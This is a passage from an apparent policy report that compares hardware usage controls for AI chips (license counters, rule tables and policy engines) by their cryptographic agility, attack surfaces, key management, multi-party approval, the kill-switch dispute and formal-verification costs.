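Proposals to regulate remote use come closer to needing a programmable engine. By February 2026, when Tang and Tran wrote, the House had passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud access to advanced chips under export-control law. They report that such proposals often set thresholds for the scale or duration of use, which a customer can evade by splitting a job among many small rentals. Several experts they consulted thought that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower, which would expose more lawful users to monitoring. A log that travels with the data would avoid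 the need for a lower threshold if all the rented chips kept one, because the pieces of a split training run must eventually exchange results.

### Replacing a signature algorithm

Making licensing decisions off-chip does not help if the signature algorithm fails, because an attacker who can forge the authorizer's signature can issue licenses that the chip will accept. Whether a design can replace its signature algorithm is therefore a separate question from whether it can change the rule.

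The main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* fixes both the signature algorithm and the authorizer's public key when the chip is made. The key is part of the circuit, so nobody can load a different one. The algorithm, ECDSA, is a widely used method based on elliptic curves. Its security depends on the difficulty of calculating the private key from the public one, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could do. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for flexHEG updates, and they suggest that AI might speed up progress in quantum computing.

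This concern became more pressing in December 2026. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers at each company had found flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on, through tests of unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and are not new. According to the two companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

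The statement names no algorithm, so it does not establish that ECDSA is weaker than people thought. Outside experts have tried to work out from the NSA's advice whether it is. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes a passage telling operators to look for certain algorithms, including ECDSA on any curve other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, and the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything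 using elliptic curves or RSA, another older method.

A fixed algorithm is dangerous whoever is right. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA treated the ability to replace cryptography as being as important as its strength, and told operators to pay special attention to equipment they cannot update. A hardwired counter cannot be updated, by design. Otto also reports that the US government has moved its own deadline for completing the move to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that a chip with hardwired ECDSA that entered development in January 2027 would not displace its predecessors until around that deadline or years after it.

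#### Why a newer algorithm is not a complete answer

A designer could hardwire a post-quantum algorithm instead, but researchers have had less time to test the newer ones for weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No working system relied on HAWK, but a chip that had hardwired it would have needed replacing.

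ML-DSA, the signature standard that the NSA favours, is in a much better position. It is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that this attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far out of reach. The group expects the attack to improve, but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standard in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI state that the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to the lattice work. The group recommends combining algorithms based on different mathematics and building systems whose algorithms engineers can replace quickly.

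#### Replacement on a policy engine

A policy engine can change its algorithm through an ordinary firmware update:

1. The authorizer prepares firmware that contains the new algorithm and new public keys, and signs it with the old algorithm.
2. The chip checks the old signature, installs the firmware and raises its minimum version number, so that the owner cannot go back.
3. From then on, the chip accepts only licenses and updates signed with the new algorithm.

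With three-month licenses, the authorizer could move every chip still in use to the new algorithm within about three months of releasing the update, whereas new silicon would take years. But it must do so before anyone breaks the old algorithm, because after that an attacker could forge the authorizer's signature on a false update. A smuggler could also keep chips switched off until the old algorithm is broken, then forge licenses that their old firmware would accept.

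Secure boot normally begins with a small program in read-only memory, which updates cannot change. This program checks the first piece of firmware with an algorithm and key fixed at the factory. If that algorithm is broken, an attacker who can rewrite the chip's firmware storage can load their own firmware, even if the official version uses a newer algorithm.

Designers have to build the remedy for these fixed parts into the chip from the start. They could require two signatures on every license and on the first piece of firmware, one from an established algorithm and one from a post-quantum algorithm, so that a forger would have to break both. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a similar hedge for its hardwired counter, mixing blocks that use different algorithms with some that use no cryptography at all. An attacker who broke one algorithm could unlock only some of the blocks,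 and the rest would still stop the chip. The hedge would delay a complete bypass, but each failure would remove a layer of protection that the authorizer could restore only by replacing the chip.

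## How each design can fail or be misused

An attacker who can forge signatures can defeat all three designs, but forgery is rarely the easiest attack. An owner might find a bug that lets them skip the signature check, or use laboratory tools to alter the circuit that performs it. Someone could also steal the authorizer's keys, and the chip would accept instructions signed with them. The resulting harm depends on what the mechanism can control.

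### What each design receives, stores and reaches

A hardwired license counter receives only licenses, all in the same short format. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each security block stores a public key, a nonce and an allowance that returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The block controls one small task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and either performs it or does not. A separate processor on the chip could carry nonces out and licenses in, but an attacker who took it over could withhold licenses, not forge them.

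A chip with a rule table receives signed tables as well as licenses. For each request, it also reads a number format and a partner's identity. The owner can't falsify these but chooses which requests to make. The chip must store the table, its version number and the permitted range for each value. A new table can change charges and link speeds, but the table's logic doesn't need to read the data crossing the links.

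A policy engine receives signed code, but also much material that the authorizer has not signed. In the flexHEG design, this includes logs from other chips, declarations of planned work and the kernels that the owner submits. If the engine mishandles a malformed declaration, an owner might take control of it without forging anything. The engine stores its firmware, its list of accepted signers and, in Petrie and Aarne's specification, months of logs. It also holds a private key for signing attestations, and an attacker who extracted that key could produce false reports of compliance. A counter that uses public-key signatures does not hold a private key.

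A policy engine's access depends on where it is installed. Policy code on Nvidia's GPU System Processor could access everything on the chip. On a network card, it could read the memory that holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A device that only measured power could access neither the chip's contents nor that memory.

The table below gives sizes for the main parts of the trusted computing base. The counter figures come from published circuits. Nobody has published a complete rule table or policy engine, so the other rows use the invented 1 KB table, a scaled estimate, and existing software of the kind a policy engine would need.

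| Part | Needed by | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signature check in hardware | License counter | About 9,000 gates, or up to 40,000 transistors |
| Random number generator for nonces | License counter | About 70 transistors |
| Storage for one copy of the 1 KB table | Rule table, in addition to a signature check | 8,192 bits, or about 49,000 transistors at six per bit |
| Processor with 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power | Policy engine | Roughly 1 billion transistors, if size scales with power |
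| Small operating-system core, such as seL4 | Policy engine | About 8,700 lines of C when first proved correct |
| Checker for restricted code, such as Linux's eBPF verifier | Policy engine that runs restricted code | Roughly 20,000 lines of C |
| Drivers, encryption software and the policy itself | Policy engine | No published figure |

The policy engine clearly has far more in it that could go wrong than the fixed license counter does, and its largest parts may be the ones nobody has written yet. Gate counts and lines of code are not directly comparable, though, because a billion transistors of repeated arithmetic circuits can be easier to understand than a few thousand lines of intricate code.

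The estimate of the counter's size may be too low. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors tight for a block that also has to detect interference and hide its power use from an attacker's instruments, since smartcard makers devote considerable chip area to such defences. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 4 billion, or 5 per cent of an H100, whereas 10,000 blocks of the smaller size would take up 0.5 per cent. The designers could use fewer blocks, but then an attacker would have fewer to defeat.

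### Logical flaws and physical attacks

A logical flaw is a mistake in a design or its code, so every chip with that design has it. In a physical attack, someone tampers with a particular chip in their possession, for example by disturbing its power supply or editing its circuits. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who is sceptical of the whole approach, argues that if a programming error lets an attacker run their own code on the mechanism, one attack works on every chip. If the attacker must instead use custom equipment to extract a different key from each chip, he notes, the cost rises with the number of chips.

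The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It can spend at most $100,000 per chip, so it could not afford a physical attack that cost more than that. But if it found a logical flaw for $10 million, the first 10,000 chips would cost $1,000 each to unlock, and another 10,000 would cost almost nothing.

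Spreading a counter over many blocks is a strong defence against physical attacks. Suppose an attacker has to bypass 1,000 blocks, and each attempt has an independent 99 per cent chance of succeeding without damaging the chip. The chance of bypassing all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But the blocks are copies of one another, so a mistake in the license check would appear in all 1,000. This is one reason the paper recommends mixing several block designs on the same chip. It also warns that a mistake outside the blocks could let an owner rewrite a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Auditors would have to check the chip's layout to rule this out.

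#### Physical attacks on all three designs

Secure boot is a common target. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks in which someone replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage during the signature check so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can defend against this by making the chip repeat the check and compare the results. A rule table or policy engine that relies on one start-up check is more vulnerable to this attack than a counter with thousands of separate checks.

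Ansari points out that enclosing a policy engine lets designers concentrate their defences on one hardened boundary, which scattered blocks lack. However, this creates a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets through the enclosure and defeats the processor has defeated the whole mechanism.

Good enclosures exist for much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM model. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat. Some enclosures respond to intrusion by permanently disabling the chip, so a false alarm would destroy expensive equipment, and a saboteur might trigger the response on purpose.

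Current AI chips offer little protection against physical attack. According to Ansari's summary, RAND's 2024 report found that the security features on Nvidia's H100 were designed for cloud customers who share machines, and do not protect the GPU's own operation from such attacks.

#### Matching attackers to attacks

Ansari divides attackers into three groups by their resources. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for logical flaws. Well-funded non-state groups could also carry out selected physical attacks with commercially available tools. States have laboratories that can edit circuits directly, but even they would find it uneconomical to do this to thousands of chips one by one.

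The greater danger from a state is therefore supply-chain tampering. A backdoor added during design or manufacture would, like a logical flaw, affect a whole production run. All three designs are vulnerable, but a backdoor in a license counter could do little more than grant or block use, while one in a policy engine could expose everything the engine can read.

Ansari concludes that a mechanism does not have to be tamper-proof. Against companies and non-state groups, it has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as nuclear safeguards do. This standard suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it helps less with smuggled chips because inspectors will not see them.

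### Two failures of updatable logic

AMD's processors accept signed updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that determine how a processor carries out each command. In February 2025, Google security researchers disclosed that they could make AMD processors accept microcode that AMD had not signed. The flaw affected the first four generations of AMD's Zen processors, and AMD later added the fifth to the list of those affected.

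The mistake was in how the processor recognised AMD's public key. It computed a short fingerprint of the key supplied with each update and compared it with a value stored in the chip. AMD chose a fingerprint method that is safe only while its internal key remains secret, but used an example key from a published US standard. The researchers could therefore construct a different public key with the same fingerprint and sign their own updates. As a harmless demonstration, they made the processor's random number generator return 4 every time.

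A license counter could contain the same kind of mistake, and an attacker who found it could issue unlimited licenses. The mistake was more serious in AMD's case because the forged messages were code that could change what the processor's instructions did, and so undermine software that relied on those instructions.

The attack required administrator access to the computer, which is hard for an outsider to get but which the owner of an AI chip already has. AMD distributed a fix through firmware updates, but an owner who wanted to load forged microcode could decline to install it. The case supports the view that engineers can correct a faulty check after sale, but only if the owner wants the correction or something else forces it.

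Restricting what code may do adds protection, but the restrictions can also fail. To decide whether a program is safe, Linux's eBPF verifier works out the range of values each number in it could take. In March 2020, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how the verifier calculated these ranges for some 32-bit operations. The verifier approved a program that could read and alter the operating system's own memory, and Paul used it to give an ordinary account full control of an Ubuntu computer. A change meant to make the calculation more precise had introduced the error a few months earlier.

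The owner could not submit such a program to a policy engine, because the engine runs only policies that the authorizer has signed. But the same error would give more power to anyone who controlled the policy-signing keys. Besides returning wrong verdicts, their code could take over the firmware, including the part that decides which updates to accept.

### How AI changes the search for flaws

In 2026, AI models became powerful tools for finding such flaws, as Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic discoveries showed. Designers can use these tools to check a mechanism before releasing it, but attackers can also use them after its release.

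An attacker needs only one flaw, so better tools help a small design more than a large one. Suppose programmers leave one serious flaw in every 1,000 lines and an AI search finds 99 per cent of them. A design with 10,000 lines would have an average of 0.1 flaws left, and about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one. A design with 200,000 lines would have an average of two left, and about an 86 per cent chance of at least one. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the search misses flaws at random.)

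Attackers also have more time than designers. If engineers finish a chip in 2027 and owners still use it in 2032, attackers can search it for flaws with AI models five years newer than the designers had. Nobody can repair a hardwired counter once the chip is made, although the counter may be small enough for engineers to prove its logic correct before manufacture. With a policy engine, the authorizer can repeat the search with each new generation of models and send out fixes.

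Repairs to security flaws may not arrive in time. Rohlf expects patching to be harder than for ordinary software because the device is in the adversary's hands. Short licenses can force owners to install a repair, unless they have already used the flaw to skip the license check. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published repair, and an AI model that compares the old code with the new could find the flaw before slower owners have updated.

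Keeping the code secret would gain little. Rohlf assumes that a state would extract the firmware from a chip and analyse it, or try to steal the source code from the developers. Publishing the code therefore helps the most capable attackers less than weaker ones, and it lets outside researchers report flaws.

### Stolen keys and abuse by the authorizer

Anyone who holds the right keys can control even a flawless mechanism. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that someone who stole a license counter's key could issue unlimited licenses and so bypass the mechanism completely. But the thief could not use the key to stop anyone else's chips, because a license can only add to an allowance. Stopping chips requires an authorizer to withhold licenses or an attacker to destroy every copy of the key. If an attacker did destroy every copy, each chip would halt permanently once its allowance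 ran out.

The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several countries so that nobody can destroy every copy, but each backup gives thieves another copy to target. It also suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that with ten equal batches, the theft of one key would expose a tenth of the chips. Licenses that last several days would give the authorizer time to restore service if an attacker cut its communications.

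With a rule table, someone who stole a key could, for example, raise a link-speed cap to allow a secret training run, or lower it to slow a competitor's data centre. The permitted ranges limit the damage. If the chip in the worked example accepts no weight below 0.1, the thief could at most set every weight to 0.1, which would let owners do up to ten times as much work on each license.

With a policy engine, the thief can do anything the processor's access allows. If the engine can read the chip's memory and send data over the network, malicious policy code could copy a model's weights. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 140 GB, which an 800-gigabit-per-second network card could send in 1.4 seconds. Malicious code could also sign false attestations or halt chips whenever the thief chooses.

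The most lasting damage would come from an update that changed the list of accepted signers. An attacker who controlled enough keys to sign one update could replace everyone else's keys with their own. The legitimate authorizer could then no longer sign a correction that the chips would accept.

A lawful authorizer can misuse the same powers. Ansari warns that under central control of computing power, large AI companies might influence the regulator to hold back smaller rivals, and authoritarian governments might use the controls against their opponents. A government that controlled a license counter could punish a company by refusing to renew its licenses. With policy code, it could punish the company more selectively and less visibly, for example by slowing only certain kinds of work. If the code were open to inspection, the company could at least see this happening.

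### Approval by several parties

K-of-n approval makes theft and abuse harder, because an attacker must control k keys to issue an instruction. But n − k + 1 parties can block an instruction by refusing to approve it or losing their keys, because fewer than k parties then remain. The right value of k therefore depends on whether misuse or blocking is the worse danger.

Suppose each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of theft over a chip's lifetime, and a separate 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable. These figures are invented, but they show how the two risks move against each other:

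| Rule | Keys needed to issue an instruction | Refusals or lost keys that block it | Chance that thieves can issue one | Chance that nobody can issue one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The benefit shrinks if the risks are not independent. If all five parties buy the same signing device, one flaw could expose all five keys. Similarly, three close allies who always vote together are effectively one party.

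A chip without a license stops, so blocking a license shuts the chip down. Under a 5-of-5 rule, where all five parties must approve a license, any one of them can stop every chip by doing nothing. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it would take at least three. This matters for treaties, where a government may fear a rival's refusal more than its approval.

#### Stricter approval for code than for values

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more approvals for whole-system updates than for changes to values. This makes sense because new policy code can do more harm than a new limit. With five parties, for example, the chip could require four signatures for code and three for values.

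The chip must be able to tell whether the parties approved a file as data or as code. If one procedure checked both, the signed message would have to include the file's type. Otherwise an attacker might take a file that three parties approved as data and have the chip run it as code.

Changes to the list of signers need the strictest approval rule. If three of the five parties could change the list, they could remove the other two and then approve any code they liked. Under the 4-of-5 rule, four parties could still remove the fifth, so a country that expects to be outvoted would have reason to demand unanimity for this one kind of change.

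Requiring many signatures for new code also slows repairs, because a security patch is code. If four signatures are required, two governments could block the repair of a flaw that both were secretly using. Nobody can repair a license counter or the fixed logic of a rule table, so these avoid the dispute but keep any flaws they have.

Signatures prove that parties approved an update, but they cannot prove that no other update exists. Petrie and Aarne note that proving this would probably require evidence from every device that holds a copy of the private key. An owner who delivers updates to the chips by hand can at least refuse any file that the authorizer has not published, but an owner whose chips receive updates directly over a network cannot.

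#### Permissions that nobody can revoke

Some buyers will want a guarantee that no future authorizer can switch their chips off entirely. The irrevocable baseline that Petrie and Aarne consider would provide this guarantee, because updates could not change the part of the guarantee logic that contains it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, liken such a baseline to a bill of rights.

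Letting chips run indefinitely at a reduced speed after their license expires does little to protect small owners and still lets the largest owners train substantial models. RAND's offline licensing proposal, as Ansari describes it, would let a GPU with an expired license run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. A hospital with 100 chips would be left with the equivalent of one. A company with 100,000 chips that each normally perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would still have 10¹⁸ per second in total, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 116 days.

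A permanent minimum also makes some flaws permanent. Suppose researchers find that a certain input makes the baseline rules run the chip at full speed. The authorizer can write a corrected version, but the design guarantees that nobody can remove the original. An owner who prefers the flawed version can keep it and ignore every later license and update. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside and say that patching would require the users' cooperation.

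Designers could allow a unanimous vote to replace the baseline, but this weakens the promise because a buyer would then rely on at least one party to refuse any harmful change. If that party also refused a necessary repair, the flaw would remain.

### The dispute over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the agency said it had information about a backdoor in the chip and demanded documents. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded by repeating that the company's GPUs contain no kill switches, spyware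 or backdoors.

Reber's article for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also opposed American proposals to add such controls. It called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip creates a single point of failure. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a wrongful shutdown could endanger lives. The article also argued that the controls would damage trust in American technology, which is a commercial as well as a security concern for Nvidia because it sells worldwide.

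Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 and whose keys the government would have had access to. Nvidia points out that researchers soon found serious flaws and that the government's access undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw was a 16-bit checksum that was too short to prevent forgery. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that this let users keep the chip's encryption while denying the government its access. The case is relevant to usage control because a simple, hardwired design still contained a mistake, which favoured the user over the authority that the design was meant to serve.

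The disagreement is partly about what counts as a backdoor. Nvidia objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", whereas the published proposals would tell buyers about the mechanism. Disclosure answers the charge of secrecy but not the objection to remote control, because a buyer who knows about the control still has to trust whoever holds it. Nvidia accepts monitoring that the customer controls. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

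Proponents reply that restrictive hardware is already common. A later CNAS paper (2024) cites the iPhone, whose hardware prevents unauthorized applications from being installed, and video games that rely on a security chip in the player's computer. These examples weaken Nvidia's claim that such restrictions have no place in trustworthy products, because the iPhone's owner does not control its restrictions. They are less relevant to remote shutdown, because Apple's restriction stops unapproved software from running but does not make the whole phone depend on regular permission from a government.

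Not all the proposals have the single point of failure that Nvidia describes. A license counter with thousands of blocks has no such point in its circuits, and requiring approval from k of n keyholders removes the one in the authorizer's keys. The proposals are also mostly for data-centre chips, not chips in medical scanners. Nvidia's objection is stronger against a policy engine in which one processor and one signing key could halt the chip and read its memory. It hardly applies to the Chip Security Act, whose June 2026 version does not call for a kill switch.

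#### What would reassure a rival state

China complained about a backdoor that Nvidia says does not exist. If license counters were required and the United States alone held the keys, China would face an acknowledged version of what it feared. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist such leverage, and considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often used as a model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent but cannot shut the sites down. According to Ansari, the flexHEG researchers thought their original vision of fully automatic compliance checks was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

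The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes sharing control of the mechanisms and making them fully open source and auditable. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that open designs can hide deliberate weaknesses. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency placed subtle flaws in two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that rival states develop the design together and justify each choice, which would make it harder for anyone to insert a flaw unnoticed.

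If the states cannot cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in every device, one from each bloc of countries. The device would lock if the processors disagreed, so neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to approve forbidden work. In their example, using two processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent. They reject the cheaper option of having each bloc build the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the license mechanism and use it to restrict the other.

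With the two-processor design, a bloc that had hidden a backdoor in its processor could still make it disagree with the other processor on purpose and lock the other bloc's devices. Petrie and Aarne recognise that using several suppliers may increase the risk of sabotage by one compromised processor. With three processors and a majority vote, one processor could no longer halt the chip alone, but the two blocs would have to agree on who builds the third.

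## The cost of checking each design

Two blocs that share control of a mechanism, or a company that depends on licensed chips, will want to check that the mechanism does what its designers promised. This requires stating the intended rule precisely, proving that the logic follows it, checking each later update, and confirming that the manufactured chip matches the design.

| Task | License counter | Rule table | Policy engine |
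|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule | A few short properties, once | The same, plus an aim for each table | A new statement for each policy |
| Prove the logic | One small circuit | The counter and one evaluator | A processor, its firmware and an interpreter |
| Check each update | Only the amount on each license | Automatic analysis of the new values | A separate argument for each program |
| Match the chip to the design | The counter and every path around it | The same, plus the evaluator and its memory | The processor, its connections and the software loaded on it |

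### Three properties of a license counter

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives rules for how the allowance in each security block starts, rises, falls and runs out. Engineers would turn these rules into properties that a computer can check. Three important ones are:

1. If the allowance is zero, the block performs no operation.
2. The allowance rises only when the block accepts a license with a valid signature, and only by the amount on that license.
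3. The block never accepts the same license twice.

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a circuit can reach. It turns the circuit and the property into logical formulas and searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. It can't try the states one at a time, because a 64-bit allowance and a 128-bit nonce alone have 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, combinations.

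*From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results when a tool checks a property of a design. "Proven" means the property holds in every reachable state for all time. "Falsified" means the tool found a sequence of inputs that violates it. "Bounded" means the tool found no violation within a certain number of clock cycles after reset, but ran out of time before it could prove or falsify the property. A bounded result is weak evidence that a license counter works correctly, because a search of the first few hundred cycles would miss a fault that appears only after four billion operations.

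The tool can use induction to prove that a property always holds. It checks that the property holds at reset, and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. A true property can fail the second check because that check also covers states that the circuit can never reach.

Suppose a counter keeps a one-bit flag that is 1 when exactly one operation remains. The circuit switches the arithmetic off after any operation that begins with the flag at 1. The tool checks a state in which the allowance is 1, the flag is 0 and the arithmetic is on. The next operation reduces the allowance to zero, but the arithmetic stays on, which violates the first property. The real circuit never enters that state, because it always sets the flag correctly. The engineer therefore adds a helper assertion, "the flag is 1 exactly when the allowance is 1", and the tool proves both statements together. Finding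 enough helper assertions is the hard part, and Ding and colleagues say it can take experienced engineers months on a complex design.

A model checker can't prove the third property for random nonces without an added assumption. It treats a random number as an input that could take any value, so it will report that the block might draw the same nonce twice and accept an old license again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licenses, so engineers could have the tool assume that nonces never repeat. The paper also proposes blocks that build each nonce from the block's identity and a stored count of licenses. This needs about 2,000 write-once bits for daily licenses over five years, but it would let engineers prove the property without relying on chance.

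The signature check is probably too complex to analyse along with the rest of the block. Engineers could replace it with a single input, "valid" or "not valid", when proving properties of the rest, and prove separately that the check's circuit carries out the standard algorithm. Neither proof would show that signatures can't be forged, which remains an assumption about the cryptography.

Ruling out paths around the blocks may be the most expensive part of checking a hardwired counter, because engineers have to examine the layout of the whole accelerator, not just 9,000 gates. After that, they have no updates to check, whereas with a counter in firmware, someone must check every release that could replace it.

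### Analysing each new table

Engineers can check a table's evaluator for every possible table at once, because the model checker treats the table's contents as inputs. It tests properties such as "the chip always applies the lowest-numbered matching entry". If the engineers also require the charge to equal the exact product of weight and operations, the model checker would find overflows like the one in the earlier example.

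A short program can then analyse each new table. The example table matches requests by number format and chip group, which have 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations. But its 64 entries can include at most 64 formats and 64 groups, and the evaluator treats all other formats alike and all other groups alike. The program therefore has to check at most 65 × 65 = 4,225 cases. Comparing each with all 64 entries takes about 270,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

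The program could report any entry that never takes effect, or any request for which the new table is looser than the old one. It would also have caught the authorizer's mistake in version 2 of the example, but only if the authorizer had specified that no link outside the pod should exceed 1 Mb/s, because the program can't infer that limit from the table.

### Policy code and Rice's theorem

The interpreter in a policy engine also needs checking only once. Engineers would prove that no policy can write outside its own memory, exceed its step budget or reach the hardware except through approved calls. These properties confine a policy, but they do not make its verdicts correct. A policy that approved every job would satisfy all three, so each new policy needs a separate argument that its verdicts are correct.

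Rice's theorem limits how much of that argument a tool can automate. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, if the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. No algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every program.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a policy would ever approve a training run above 10²⁵ operations. Take any program Q, and write a policy that first runs Q and approves everything if Q finishes. This policy would approve such a training run if and only if Q finishes, so the tool could determine whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

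The theorem allows an engineer to prove that a particular policy is correct, and it allows tools that sometimes return "cannot tell". An authorizer could refuse to sign any policy that its tool could not settle, but it would then reject some good ones.

The theorem does not apply to a restricted language that limits every loop and fixes the size of every input. Each policy then always finishes and has a finite number of cases, so a tool could in principle settle any question about its verdicts by trying every case. In practice there may be far too many cases to try. A policy with 100 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible paths.

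Engineers can often check a policy without trying every case. The policy that caps training computation adds up as many as a million log entries and blocks the step if the total is too high. To prove the addition correct, an engineer would show that after any number of entries, the running total equals the sum of the entries so far. If each addition keeps this true, the final total is correct. But this proof covers only the addition on one chip. Proving that no group of chips can exceed the limit requires a separate argument that covers restarts, outside data and chips that keep working while they send results.

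How an engine loads policies affects how much of this work must be repeated. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, counts proof maintenance among the biggest costs of formal proof, because a small change to a program can affect many proofs. Replacing the whole firmware, as the flexHEG reports specify, could mean redoing proofs about the drivers and the encryption software as well as the policy. With a separate interpreter, the proofs about it remain valid when the policy changes.

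### What proofs have cost

The usual benchmark is the proof that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system core, follow a formal specification. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, according to andygauge, a personal blog. Estimates of the effort range from 20 to 25 person-years, or roughly 350 to 435 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, a license counter written in 1,000 lines of firmware would take two to three person-years, and a 20,000-line program like Linux's eBPF verifier would take 46 to 57. These figures are only a rough guide, because effort also depends on how closely the parts of a program interact.

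The seL4 proofs still need work. According to abstracts for the seL4 Summit (2026), engineers needed new techniques to extend the kernel's security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. Another team is improving tools that prove the compiled machine code matches the C source code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

Nvidia already uses a provable language, SPARK, for some GPU firmware. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes this work through interviews with Nvidia staff. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it had reason to choose a successful example. In a three-month trial in late 2018, a small team converted nearly all of two programs from C. Nvidia had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than fifty by mid-2022. They used it for checks on the GPU firmware image and parts of the boot ROM, among other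 things. One manager had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but called the actual delay "a minor annoyance" when teams kept to small, isolated components.

A firmware license counter would be a component of this kind. However, Nvidia's teams mostly proved the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads past the end of an array, and proved that code fully matched its specification only in selected parts. Proving the absence of run-time errors would not be enough for a license counter, because a counter that never subtracted anything could also be free of them.

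Proving properties of existing firmware written in ordinary C is harder. In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) tried six automatic verification tools on Intel's TDX Module, which is security-critical firmware. The tools lacked support for language features that firmware commonly uses, and some could not parse the code. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* calls this gap between industrial firmware and academic tools "structural". A manufacturer might therefore have to rewrite a counter before proving anything about it.

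For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne estimated the effort of designing the mechanism and developing its checks:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Assess existing processors | 2–4 |
| Design the guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| Create a language for describing AI jobs, and a system to check the descriptions | About 20 |
| Translate the chip's programs into that language | About 4 |
| Develop checks for basic rules | 4 |
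| Explore checks for more sophisticated rules | 10 or more |

The total is at least 50 to 82 person-years, excluding the secure enclosure. At least 38 of those would go into describing jobs and checking rules rather than into the processor. The estimates date from April 2025 and cover research and design, so a seL4-style proof of the finished processor would take additional work.

### Proofs written by AI

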